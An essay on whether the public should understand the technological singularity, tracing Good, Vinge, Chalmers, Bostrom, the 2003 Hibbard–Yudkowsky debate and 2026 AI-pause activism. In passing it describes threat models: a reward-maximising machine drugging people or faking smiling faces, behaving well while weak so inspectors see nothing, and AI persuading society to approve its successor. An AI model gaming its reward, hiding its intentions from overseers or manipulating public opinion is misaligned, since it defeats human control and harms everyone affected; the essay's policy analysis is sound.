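# Should the public be expected to understand the technological singularity? Lay knowledge, worry and participation in AI risk

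## What the public would be expected to understand

The technological singularity is the predicted point at which machines smarter than humans take over the design of still smarter machines, making events very hard to foresee. A British statistician set out the argument for such a process in 1965, and several of the writers who took it up think it could end in human extinction. If they are right, the outcome matters to everyone, and most people have no professional knowledge of AI or AI policy. Since at least 2002, those who expect machines to overtake human intelligence have disagreed about what to expect of these lay people. One view is that citizens must understand the singularity and bring it under political control. Another is that ordinary people have better things to worry about. A third is that citizens need only judge what AI should be for and which experts to believe, and can leave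 the theory to specialists.

### From a clever machine to human extinction

The statistician was I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

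It is not obvious that a machine better at design than people could design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010). He assumed that people build a machine, M1, that is more intelligent than they are, and that greater intelligence makes for better design. M1 can then design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Since people designed M1, it can design something more intelligent than itself. Its successor can do the same, and intelligence keeps increasing for as long as each machine does what it is able to do.

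The sequence leads to superintelligence, a machine mind that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those tasks. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, even though they can do things no individual can. Nobody can have a conversation with the scientific community, for example. Chalmers defined superintelligence more roughly, as intelligence at least as far beyond that of the most intelligent human as that human's is beyond a mouse's.

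The word "singularity" came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who used it in a 1983 magazine piece and popularized it ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He meant a point at which "our models must be discarded", and compared it to the arrival of humans among the animals, when nothing in a rabbit's experience would have helped it forecast a city. Vinge thought this point could be reached in several ways, including networks that "wake up" and improvements to the human brain, but the debate about what the public should understand has mostly concerned machines.

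How fast the climb would go is a separate matter. Takeoff speed means how long passes between human-level AI and AI far beyond it, and so how long a public has to react. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, which an online reading group summarised in *Superintelligence 6*, has a slow takeoff (decades or centuries), a moderate one (months or years) and a fast one (minutes to days). Bostrom modelled the pace as a fraction:

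rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the machine supplies most of the effort, each gain in intelligence increases optimization power and, unless recalcitrance rises too, brings the next gain sooner. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. The summary questions this with an example. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, its own staff, who spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, would save 0.05% of their time. Feedback that weak would take a very long time to have much effect.

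The speed of a takeoff matters a great deal for the public. People could learn about it as it happened if it took decades. A takeoff lasting days would leave no time to hold an election or even explain the news, so people would need to understand it beforehand for that understanding to help.

The idea of a singularity does not by itself imply danger. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and Chalmers listed a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible results. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". For AI, that means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

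The argument from an intelligence explosion to that outcome needs two more premises: that the machine would have the power to override people, and that its goals would leave out their welfare. It doesn't require the machine to be malicious. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. *Artificial intelligence*, an article for general readers in The Conversation by two co-founders of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, makes the same point with gorillas. They are dying out mostly because humans control their environment, and hardly at all because humans hate them.

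Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge included this condition when he quoted Good, but Chalmers's quotation stops just before it. Someone who meets the argument second-hand could easily learn about the intelligence explosion and miss the condition.

### Four levels of understanding

Understanding the singularity can mean any of four quite different things: recognising the word, following the core argument, weighing the objections to it, or judging whom to trust about it.

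People can recognise the word "singularity" without agreeing on what it means. Someone who knows it from a film may take it to be the day computers become conscious and turn on their makers. Others use it for humans merging with technology, as in the futurist Ray Kurzweil's best-selling book, or for the way digital photography wiped out film. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* catalogues such usages and sets the consciousness version aside as unhelpful, on the ground that the danger lies in what a machine can do, whether or not it feels anything. "Superintelligence" is also used in different ways. AFP's report in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), explained it as the theoretical point when AI's capabilities exceed human intelligence, whereas Bostrom used it for a kind of mind and set a much higher bar. Two people can therefore both tell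 a pollster that they have heard of superintelligence and mean different things by it. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the notion of the singularity would become "a commonplace" and that the event might still come as a great surprise.

A bus driver has followed the core argument if she can tell a passenger why a machine that designs machines differs from one that plays chess. Chess programs beat grandmasters without transforming the world, because being good at chess doesn't speed up the making of better chess programs. The argument requires no mathematics, and Good explained it in a few sentences. If the driver can also name the two further premises that lead from an intelligence explosion to extinction, she has followed the argument about risk as well, though she may not know where it is weak.

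A farmer who knows that the second bag of fertiliser on a field does less than the first might wonder whether intelligence works the same way. Chalmers thought this sort of doubt was the most promising objection to the argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point, however many machines are built. The farmer can't work out by reasoning alone whether AI research will lead to the explosion in the first case or the modest improvement in the second.

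He may also suspect that intelligence has a ceiling, or that cleverer systems would be no better at design. The writer Kevin Kelly has objected that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes, such as an experiment that takes a month however quickly somebody reads the results. Older objections from the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose concern whether a computer can have a mind at all. Chalmers answers Searle that, for this purpose, intelligence can mean behaviour alone, since a machine that produced superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. That seems right, and it answers many objections that lay people find natural, but not the farmer's point about fertiliser.

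The last example is a nurse who could not reproduce any of this but is good at working out whom to believe. She starts with the forecasts. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Chalmers, in 2010, would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades. Good's date was wrong, so she discounts dates, but she also sees that a missed date does not refute the mechanism. She then considers the forecasters' and warners' interests. Some of the loudest warnings come from people who run AI companies, and critics have at times dismissed these warnings as marketing, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. But companies don't usually advertise a product by warning people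 about it. The nurse would want to hear from people with no commercial interest in AI.

A person can judge whom to trust, as the nurse does, without the farmer's grasp of the objections or even the bus driver's grasp of the argument, so these kinds of understanding are not successive levels. People judge surgeons and car mechanics this way all the time. It is harder to say whether they can do it as well when the experts disagree this much and nobody has seen the thing predicted.

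### What "expected" means, and what understanding is for

Expecting the public to understand the singularity can mean demanding that they do or predicting that they will. A teacher can expect every pupil to do the homework and still expect that half of them won't. Vinge's remark about the notion becoming a commonplace was a prediction. Bostrom was making a demand when he wrote in 2002 that public awareness "should also be built up" so that political debate could begin. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) also made a demand, calling for public education and a mass movement for regulation.

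Tests and surveys can settle the prediction that people will understand the singularity, but the demand that they should understand it needs a reason, namely some benefit that would not come about without their understanding. The prediction still matters to the demand, because a demand that hardly anyone can meet is a poor basis for policy.

Understanding, worry and action are also different things. Good understood the argument better than anyone in 1965, yet he began his paper by urging people to build the machine soon. The hairdresser may lie awake worrying about the robots she has seen in films and understand very little. Someone else signs a petition because a friend asked. So a poll that records how worried people say they are doesn't show whether they understand what worries them or will do anything about it.

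Vinge doubted that action could prevent the singularity. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", he wrote, progress would continue, because the advantages of automation are so great that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. If he is right, an informed public can do little except influence the starting conditions, which he thought might still be possible. Chalmers left more room for action. His conclusion holds only without what he called defeaters, things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. The public could therefore understand his argument and decide against going ahead without contradicting any of its premises.

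Informed participation means taking part in a decision with enough knowledge to see what is at stake. A society that holds back AI may forgo cures and wealth, while one that presses on may lose everything. The main forms of participation are voting, contacting lawmakers, reporting and deliberating, and each requires different knowledge. Voters have to tell candidates' positions on AI apart while also weighing issues such as taxes and hospitals. Someone who writes to a legislator does better with a particular bill in mind. An incident report is a notice to a company, public body or database that an AI system caused harm or behaved dangerously. A person who can describe what the system did can file a useful report without having heard of Good. Deliberating requires the most knowledge. In a mini-public, a small group of citizens chosen by lot to match the population hears evidence, debates it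 and makes recommendations, and its members may have to go through the farmer's objections one at a time.

This is a practical matter in late 2026 because AI does a growing share of AI research. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts its engineers' code output at eight times the quarterly rate of 2021 to 2025. Code is only one part of research, so progress may not have risen eightfold, but the feedback is much larger than Google's 0.05%. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development in September. Voters can therefore now reasonably ask candidates how fast development should go.

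## The case that citizens must understand and take control

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted voters to take an interest in superintelligence. In *Public Education and Control* (Hibbard, 2002), a chapter of his book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, he wrote that nothing guarantees that intelligent machines will promote everyone's happiness, and that they might serve their own interests or those of a small group. Hibbard thought the public could prevent this only by understanding the issues and taking control of the machines' design.

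### Who would choose the machines' values

Hibbard thought that power ultimately comes from intelligence. A person can know about 200 other people well, he wrote in 2005, but a superintelligent machine could know everyone and talk to them all at once. It could then predict and manipulate the economy and politics. It could also do every job better and more cheaply than a person, so its owners would grow rich while most people lost any way of earning a living. Those who already had wealth and power would foresee this and try to steer the singularity to protect their positions.

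In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard contrasted the $5,000 computer on a researcher's desk with the $5 billion computers that only wealthy organisations could afford. Individual researchers might have the breakthrough ideas and want to use them for everyone's good, but they would publish or sell them, or a government would seize them, as he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s. Whoever owned the biggest computers would then set the machine's goals, which would be profit for a company and political and military power for a government.

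Hibbard argued that a democracy follows the popular will on issues the public cares about, and that lobbyists usually decide the rest. He therefore wanted public education and a broad movement, like the consumer and environmental movements, to press for regulation of AI and an agency to monitor its development.

The premise about ownership has held up well. A handful of companies own the most powerful systems, and they spend many billions of dollars on computers. The argument that lobbying makes public understanding necessary is weaker. If lobbyists win whenever the public is absent, the public must take part, but that doesn't mean people must understand the singularity. Drivers who wanted safer cars in the 1960s had to care enough to put pressure on politicians, but they didn't have to know how a crumple zone absorbs energy.

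Public understanding matters more to the next part of Hibbard's plan. He wanted to regulate AI, rather than leave it alone or adopt the ban that the computer scientist Bill Joy had suggested in 2000. Hibbard thought a ban would fail because people would want AI's benefits and outlaw projects would become ever easier to run. A public that was frightened of AI but knew nothing else about it might well demand a ban. To prefer regulation, people would have to know something about why he expected a ban to fail.

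*Open Source AI* (Hibbard, 2008) adds an argument about duty. Modern societies depend on experts who make decisions for other people, as legislators do for voters and executives do for shareholders. These agents can serve themselves at the expense of the people they represent, and the usual protection is to let those people see what the agents are doing. Hibbard reasoned that the people who design and fund superhuman AI are making decisions for all of humanity, whether or not they want to. He concluded that they owe humanity transparency, which includes publishing their designs as open source.

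This argument seems right about the duty but less convincing about open source. Shareholders can insist on audited accounts, but they usually can't make a company publish its trade secrets, and many wouldn't want it to. An inspector who sees everything and publishes only the conclusions might satisfy the duty just as well. Hibbard's own later example supports this. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016), he recalled that trade secrecy had let Volkswagen misdescribe what its emissions software did. But engineers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road, without needing the code.

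Publishing a design also makes it available to malicious and incompetent people. Hibbard replied that well-meaning developers could outcompete them, and that secrecy is more dangerous with AI than with nuclear weapons. An elite has a reason not to use its nuclear weapons, because doing so would wreck the economy it lives on, but it would lose nothing by using AI selfishly. This is a good contrast, but it supports watching the elite rather than giving everyone else the design.

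He asked more of the public than the other writers did, but he did not expect ordinary people to read the designs and left the technical checking to others. He wrote that openness would reassure people that they and the experts they trusted had a part in the decision.

### The challenge to name one regulation

Hibbard's sharpest critics agreed with him that the singularity could be a disaster. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that hoped to work out how to build "Friendly AI", meaning a superintelligence that would stay benevolent towards humans. SIAI predicted in one document that any rules Congress adopted would be unworkable, and that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were most likely to get safety right. In a critique sent to two mailing lists on 9 May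 2003, Hibbard objected that history shows the danger of relying on individuals' good intentions.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day, in the thread *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that Hibbard was worried about the wrong thing. Few people want to destroy the world, he argued, and the danger was that somebody would do it by accident. A company that tried to build a machine to maximise its profits wouldn't get them, because it wouldn't know how to make the machine pursue the goal the company intended. People who argued about which values to give an AI were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who did know how to give an AI values could give it fair ones, so there would be nothing to vote on.

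He then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics depended on, all of which he rejected. They included the claims that AI is a tool that amplifies its users' goals, that no single AI will suddenly improve itself far beyond the rest, that it is easy to give an AI a morality, and that a government worker can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.

Hibbard (2003) answered the next day that he had never said safe AI would be easy. He defended the government workers by pointing to nuclear power, where officials already judge whether a design is safe. He also argued that citizens had plenty to vote on, since an AI built for profit might enrich its owners at everyone else's expense and one built for military victory might kill many people.

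Other list members were blunter about the public. Samantha Atkins (2003) wrote that most Americans believe in demons, can't find Iraq or Brazil on a map and barely understand simple algebra. Atkins found Hibbard's faith in them touching but undeserved. Hibbard said this reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to act for humanity while despising ordinary people.

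Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, came closest to explaining why the two sides kept talking past each other. In a passage that Hibbard quotes in his message of 26 May (2003), Goertzel traced the dispute to takeoff speed. In a fast takeoff, the outcome depends entirely on whether the designers got it right, whereas a gradual one leaves room for regulation and careful peer review. He expected something in between, which he did not find very reassuring.

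Yudkowsky then challenged supporters of regulation to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would make a safe singularity more likely if a government tried to enforce it. He said none of them had managed it so far. The demand was fair, because people had been calling for "regulation" without saying what they wanted anyone to do.

On 29 May, Hibbard (2003) proposed a draft rule for regulating AI. He admitted that he had no experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement, and said his case rested on how dangerous unregulated AI would be, not on confidence in his own solution. The rule covered any machine that can perform at least 10<sup>15</sup> mathematical operations per second and that learns, meaning that its responses change over time. Such a machine could start with only one value, "human happiness". Experts in human behaviour would train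 a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that program's output would serve as the machine's reward. The rule would not cover most weather models, because they don't learn. Anyone running another harmless program could apply for an exemption and accept inspection.

Most of the message dealt with enforcement. In the strict version, only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build such machines, and the national academies of science and engineering would oversee the review of each design. In the looser version, private projects could also get licences. Inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would bear the burden of proof.

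To catch outlaws, Hibbard proposed starting with chips. Because few factories make them, a government could require manufacturers to build a control into every powerful chip. The control would stop the chip if it was part of a large cluster working on a single problem without an inspection certificate. He put the threshold for these controls at a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the main limit, and thought 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second would be ample for a chip in someone's home. Police could also recruit informers, since an ambitious AI project needs many skilled people, who can be bribed or fall out with one another. Treaties and an international inspectorate, like the one for nuclear energy, would cover other countries. These measures would be needed only until the singularity, when safe AIs could take over the job.

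Hibbard's last argument was for what he called the consent of the governed. People resist changes that others force on them, he wrote, and anyone who respects people enough to want a safe singularity for them should respect them enough to involve them in it. Unlike his other arguments, this one holds even if involving the public doesn't make the outcome safer. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even if the patient's opinions about surgery are useless, but the patient has to know roughly what the operation is and what could go wrong. For AI, the public would similarly need to follow the core argument, including its route to extinction, but wouldn't need to weigh the objections.

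Yudkowsky attacked the happiness goal the same day. In a passage quoted in Hibbard's reply of 30 May (2003), he wrote that a drug would satisfy it, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. A machine rewarded for recognising happy faces would get the most reward by producing as many things that count as happy faces as it could, and using real people for this would take more resources than using mannequins. The machine would also behave well while it was too weak to replace people, so an inspector who visited during that period would find nothing wrong.

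Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent machine would learn that human happiness means family, freedom, health and a worthwhile job. He compared it to a baby, which starts with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles and grows from them into loving its mother. He also liked to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

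The reply assumes that a machine's knowledge of what people want would determine its goals. A machine could understand that nobody wishes to be drugged and still drug people because it is rewarded for their smiles. Yudkowsky later opened his essay *Magical Categories* with Hibbard's 2001 version of the proposal to show how much a word like "happiness" leaves unspecified. Hibbard eventually conceded part of the point in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), where he wrote that an AI with this kind of goal would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still denied that it would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. The difference hardly matters to a regulator, because either way Hibbard's law would have required every powerful learning machine to pursue a goal that he later gave up.

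Yudkowsky (2003) drew a wider conclusion: "There is no divine right of democracy; it does not confer infallibility." He argued that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew, and that politicians with angry voters behind them would lack the humility to survive the singularity. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the SIAI.

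The happiness goal is poor evidence against democracy, though. It came from a scientist who had written a book on the subject, not from a voter or member of Congress. A critic on a mailing list found the flaw within hours, which supports Hibbard's view that many people should examine a design. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that a legislature cannot drop a bad idea as quickly as a mailing list can.

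Yudkowsky won the argument about the goal itself, and so far he also has the stronger argument about government workers. Engineers know what makes a reactor melt down, so an inspector can look for it, but nobody can yet tell what an AI's goals are from its design.

Hibbard had the stronger argument on enforcement. In a question for Yudkowsky (Hibbard, 2006), sent to the organisers of a conference on the singularity, he asked whether the SIAI meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how it would get other people to use its safe design. A safe design protects nobody if competitors can ignore it, and Yudkowsky proposed no way to stop them in the 2003 exchange. James Hughes, who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, also thought that regulation had received too little attention, and hoped that moderate rules would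 prevent calls for a complete ban.

Hibbard's numbers are out of date. A single AI data-centre chip now performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so his limit for a superhuman machine would apply to one component of today's systems. His idea of controlling AI through chips and treaties is still relevant, and Yudkowsky's own organisation now proposes something similar.

### Whether the public would have time

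Hibbard's plan needs time for teachers to teach, a movement to grow, and legislators to write a law and find inspectors. In 2003 he expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, because difficult technical problems would remain after the first successes and because a mind needs experience. He thought this need for experience explained why humans take decades to mature and why higher animals generally take longer than lower ones. He also thought no one could keep such a machine secret for long in an open society full of whistle-blowers. By 2005 he conceded that if the interval proved very short, an informed public might not have time to settle on a policy before those who controlled the machines controlled the world.

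In 2008 Hibbard divided the time before an intelligence explosion into two periods. In the first, before human-level AI, progress would be gradual, and people would have "plenty of time" to get to know weaker systems through voice interfaces and household robots. The second, from human-level AI to the explosion, might again last years or decades.

Hibbard was largely right about the first period. Voice assistants reached ordinary phones in the early 2010s and capable chatbots followed about a decade later. The public therefore had some twenty years after his book was published to prepare, but made little use of them. He had half expected this, writing in 2003 that the political drive for regulation would not become serious until machines showed real intelligence. If so, most of those twenty years hardly count, because the useful time to prepare begins when machines start to surprise people.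 For most people, that was when ChatGPT arrived at the end of 2022.

Hibbard's own efforts show how hard it was to educate the public in the earlier years. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his online list of his writings, includes about ten letters that the *New York Times* printed between 2004 and 2017, but several were on other subjects, such as sending people to Mars. The paper did not publish his 2019 op-ed on AI transparency. In May 2023, when chatbots were in the news every day, the *Times* and *The Guardian* both turned down another article on the same theme.

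The second period is still open, but some of Hibbard's reasons for expecting it to be long look weaker. He thought a machine would need long experience of the physical world, as a child does, before it could reason well. But language models learned mostly from text people had already written, and training one takes months. Much AI research also happens entirely on computers. His 2016 argument has lasted better. He reasoned that only a few institutions would be able to afford the first human-level AI and that it would already use its computers fairly efficiently, so it couldn't improve explosively just by finding idle machines or wasted computation.

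Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* (2026) reports that hundreds of people marched through London in November 2026 to demand a pause. One marcher said experts were warning that AI could pass human level and reach "strong superintelligence" within one or two years. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. If that forecast is right, people who start learning about AI today will be too late to get a similar law before then, but they could still press for something quicker, such as an emergency halt.

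### The debate that arrived

Hibbard also predicted, in 2008, that everyday contact with weaker AI would end the public's indifference by starting many people thinking seriously about what was coming, and that this would lead to "real political debate". He added that many politicians already knew about the singularity but kept quiet for fear of alienating voters. One exception was Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, who in a 2007 speech called engineered intelligence a potentially more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone noticed, even among people who worked on AI risk, some of whom learned of the speech only many years later.

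The debate has now begun. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported that members of Congress called for regulation after Meta's chief said in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving, and that one asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn them first. The movement looks much as Hibbard said it should. He had named the consumer, environmental and social justice movements as his models. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) carries the names of teachers' and actors' unions and a congress of Christian leaders alongside those of AI safety groups. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, held on 20 October 2026, lists among its partners the consumer group Public Citizen, the climate campaigners of the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and a nurses' union. However, the walkout demanded a freeze, and Hibbard had thought it impossible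 to stop AI.

It is less clear that everyday contact with chatbots caused this concern. The congresswoman and the London marcher both cited warnings from engineers and scientists, and the marcher admitted that what he was saying sounded like science fiction. Neither mentioned anything a chatbot had done for them. Using a chatbot may have made the warnings easier to believe, but without the warnings, people might have worried only about their jobs.

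Everyday AI has also started a different debate, about its effects on the places where people live. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on a forum for effective altruists, compares a London march against AI in February 2026, attended by about 300 people, with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The post also describes a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab, in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. Reading about human extinction did the least to make them willing to act. Hibbard would have welcomed the town meetings about data centres, but someone can oppose a data centre because of its water use without having thought about who will choose a superintelligence's values.

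So the forecast was right that there would be a debate, but only partly right about its subject. The debate also came later than he hoped, after companies had built systems that do much of their own programming.

### Yudkowsky turns to the public

By 2024 the SIAI, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had decided that it needed the general public. In its communications strategy for that year, MIRI said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It reasoned that politicians want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely as more of the public calls for it. Hibbard had made much the same argument to the institute in 2003.

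In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for general readers that MIRI had planned. They conclude that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. Sherman later held up the book at a congressional hearing and recommended it.

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also has a page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, that invites readers to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty against superintelligence. The march will go ahead only if 100,000 people pledge, and the page has shown 1,056 pledges, about one per cent of the target. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026), another forum post, gives a similar figure and complains that almost no major AI safety organisation had tried activism or coalition-building. MIRI's 2024 strategy ruled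 out investing in grass-roots campaigning on the ground that others were better at it, but MIRI's website now asks visitors to contact their representatives and join the march.

Yudkowsky has changed his mind about government more than about the danger. He still thinks the world will end by accident, because nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right goals. In 2003 the SIAI expected the most advanced projects to have the researchers most likely to get safety right, but the book's website says the companies now racing to build superintelligence have no idea what they are doing. If the leading developers can't solve the problem, governments have to stop them, because nobody else can.

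His distrust of politics hasn't gone away either. In 2024, MIRI worried that the usual bargaining would reduce good legislation to useless compromises, and that some policymakers lacked the background to reason deeply about its claims. It concluded that policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they truly understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

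MIRI therefore asks a lot of legislators and little of everyone else. Hibbard wanted citizens to control the machines' values, so they would have to consider hard questions about happiness, wealth and freedom for as long as the machines were under development. A campaign to stop development needs them to believe that superintelligence is deadly and tell their representatives so. A halt is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can count chips without judging a machine's goals. But a citizen who supports a halt only because she read in a book that she should may stop supporting it when she sees company advertisements that contradict the book.

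### Public support as a condition

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* would give the public a more formal role. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions hold: most scientists agree that the work will be safe and that people will stay in control, and there is "strong public buy-in". Scientists and celebrities backed the call on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported, and more than 71,000 people have signed it.

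Taken literally, the second condition gives the public a veto. Even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, the prohibition would stay until the public accepted it. This goes further than using public pressure to pass a law, and is close to Hibbard's consent of the governed. In the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), its co-founder Anthony Aguirre complained that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was acceptable.

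But the statement doesn't specify how to measure public support, whether by polls, referendums or votes in parliament, or what percentage would be enough. It also doesn't specify whose support counts. Americans might say yes while Europeans say no, and a superintelligence that escaped control would affect both. One sentence can't settle all this, and a longer statement would probably have attracted fewer signatures. But a government that wanted to adopt the statement would have to settle these questions, and its choice of measure could decide the result.

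The announcement gives an example of how that could happen. It reports a US poll in which only 5% of people supported the status quo of unregulated AI development. It then quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But that 95% would include anyone who had no opinion, and anyone who wanted rules for AI but had never thought about superintelligence. On a more direct question in the same poll, a smaller majority wanted development to wait until scientists agreed that it was safe. A company could make the opposite mistake by counting everyone who likes its chatbot as a supporter of superintelligence.

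The definition of superintelligence is loose too. The statement's preamble defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas the announcement has "most". A system could meet the announcement's definition years before it met the preamble's, and people might feel quite differently about those two levels of ability.

The statement also does not require the public to understand what it is accepting. Support would count whether it came from a year of public hearings or from a clever advertising campaign, and the companies that would benefit from that support also make systems that are good at persuasion. In 2016 Hibbard said the outcome he feared most was AI that slips persuasion into ordinary conversation and creates subtle peer pressure, until it controls society. Such an AI could produce strong public buy-in for its own successor. That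 would meet the second condition as written, but it would not be the informed consent that Hibbard asked for in 2003.

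## The case that lay people should not be expected to worry

Hibbard asked ordinary people to learn about superintelligence, join a movement and keep watch over the machines' values for years. Some people who also expect AI to matter a great deal would not ask this of them. The short essay *Don't Look Up* answers a friend's question about how a cashier or a waitress should think about machine learning, the method behind most modern AI. It says that such a person "has better things to worry about".

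The essay shares its title with *Don't Look Up*, a film that reached Netflix in December 2021, and was probably written soon afterwards. In the film, two astronomers discover a comet heading for Earth and mostly fail to get anyone to act. *If You Think "Don't Look Up" Is Just an Allegory About Climate* (Harper, 2021) interpreted the film as being about how badly prepared people are for any existential risk, not only climate change. The film's politicians use "Don't look up" as a slogan to get voters to ignore the comet, but the essayist sincerely advises people to ignore planet-killing meteors and leave superintelligence to "tech nerds".

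People who fear AI have drawn the opposite lesson. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, named the complacency he was warning against after the film. The podcast host Liron Shapira told David Sirota, who co-wrote the film's story, that people warning about AI are in the astronomers' position. Sirota agreed that superintelligence should be "front of mind right now".

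The comparison with a comet gives them only limited support. Anyone with a good telescope and enough mathematics can work out a comet's path, and two people who do it properly will get the same answer. The essayist's main point is that the future of AI can't be worked out in this way.

### Advice for a waitress

*Don't Look Up* uses overfishing as an example of a problem that ordinary people can help with. Everybody knows the remedy is to catch fewer fish, and voters can supply the missing political will. But public pressure can help only if somebody knows what to push for. With AI, the essayist found that the smartest people around all thought it would be important but disagreed about how things would go.

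Experts still disagree in late 2026, sometimes about basic things. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, imagined a speaker who lectures a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without explaining why anyone will soon be able to clone one. He thought that some AI safety circles similarly take superintelligence on faith, and he traced the habit to subcultures that grew out of the technology world in the early 2000s. That history starts too late, since Good made the argument for superintelligence in 1965. The dinosaur comparison has also weakened, because Anthropic's AI already writes most of the company's code, while nobody has made comparable progress towards cloning a Tyrannosaurus. But Newport is right that anyone who wants lay people to worry should explain why superintelligence might come.

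There is now more agreement about the general aim of policy, though. In September, the leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace, although they and their critics still disagree about whether to use a treaty, a freeze or ordinary regulation. The essayist's premise therefore still holds for the details of policy, but less well for its aim.

One of the remaining disagreements isn't really a matter for experts. In a summary of a podcast interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi reports that people who build AI disagree about whether humans should stay in control, and that a few of them hope for a world run by machines. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't qualify anyone to settle that question. If a waitress wants her grandchildren to live in a world run by people, her view should count, and it would be odd to tell her to wait until the engineers agree.

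Experts also disagree about some of the cases the essayist treats as clear. The recommendations in *Don't Look Up* include campaigning for a carbon tax, for rules on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous to study them) and for challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Virologists have argued bitterly about gain-of-function research, and ethicists about challenge trials. If a cashier may take a side in those disputes, expert disagreement alone can't be the reason to keep her out of the dispute about AI risk.

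The advice made more sense when she could do less. The essayist could think only of campaigning for or against regulation, asking for research subsidies, and giving money. Campaigners have since added a national walkout, a march that people can pledge to join, and a statement they can sign. In *To know or not to know*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, arisAlexis (2025) describes starting discussion groups in Barcelona, Thessaloniki and Limassol, but admits that they are not very popular yet. One more signature or one more person at a meeting changes very little, as does one more supporter of a carbon tax, so this premise no longer sets AI apart from the causes that the essayist prefers.

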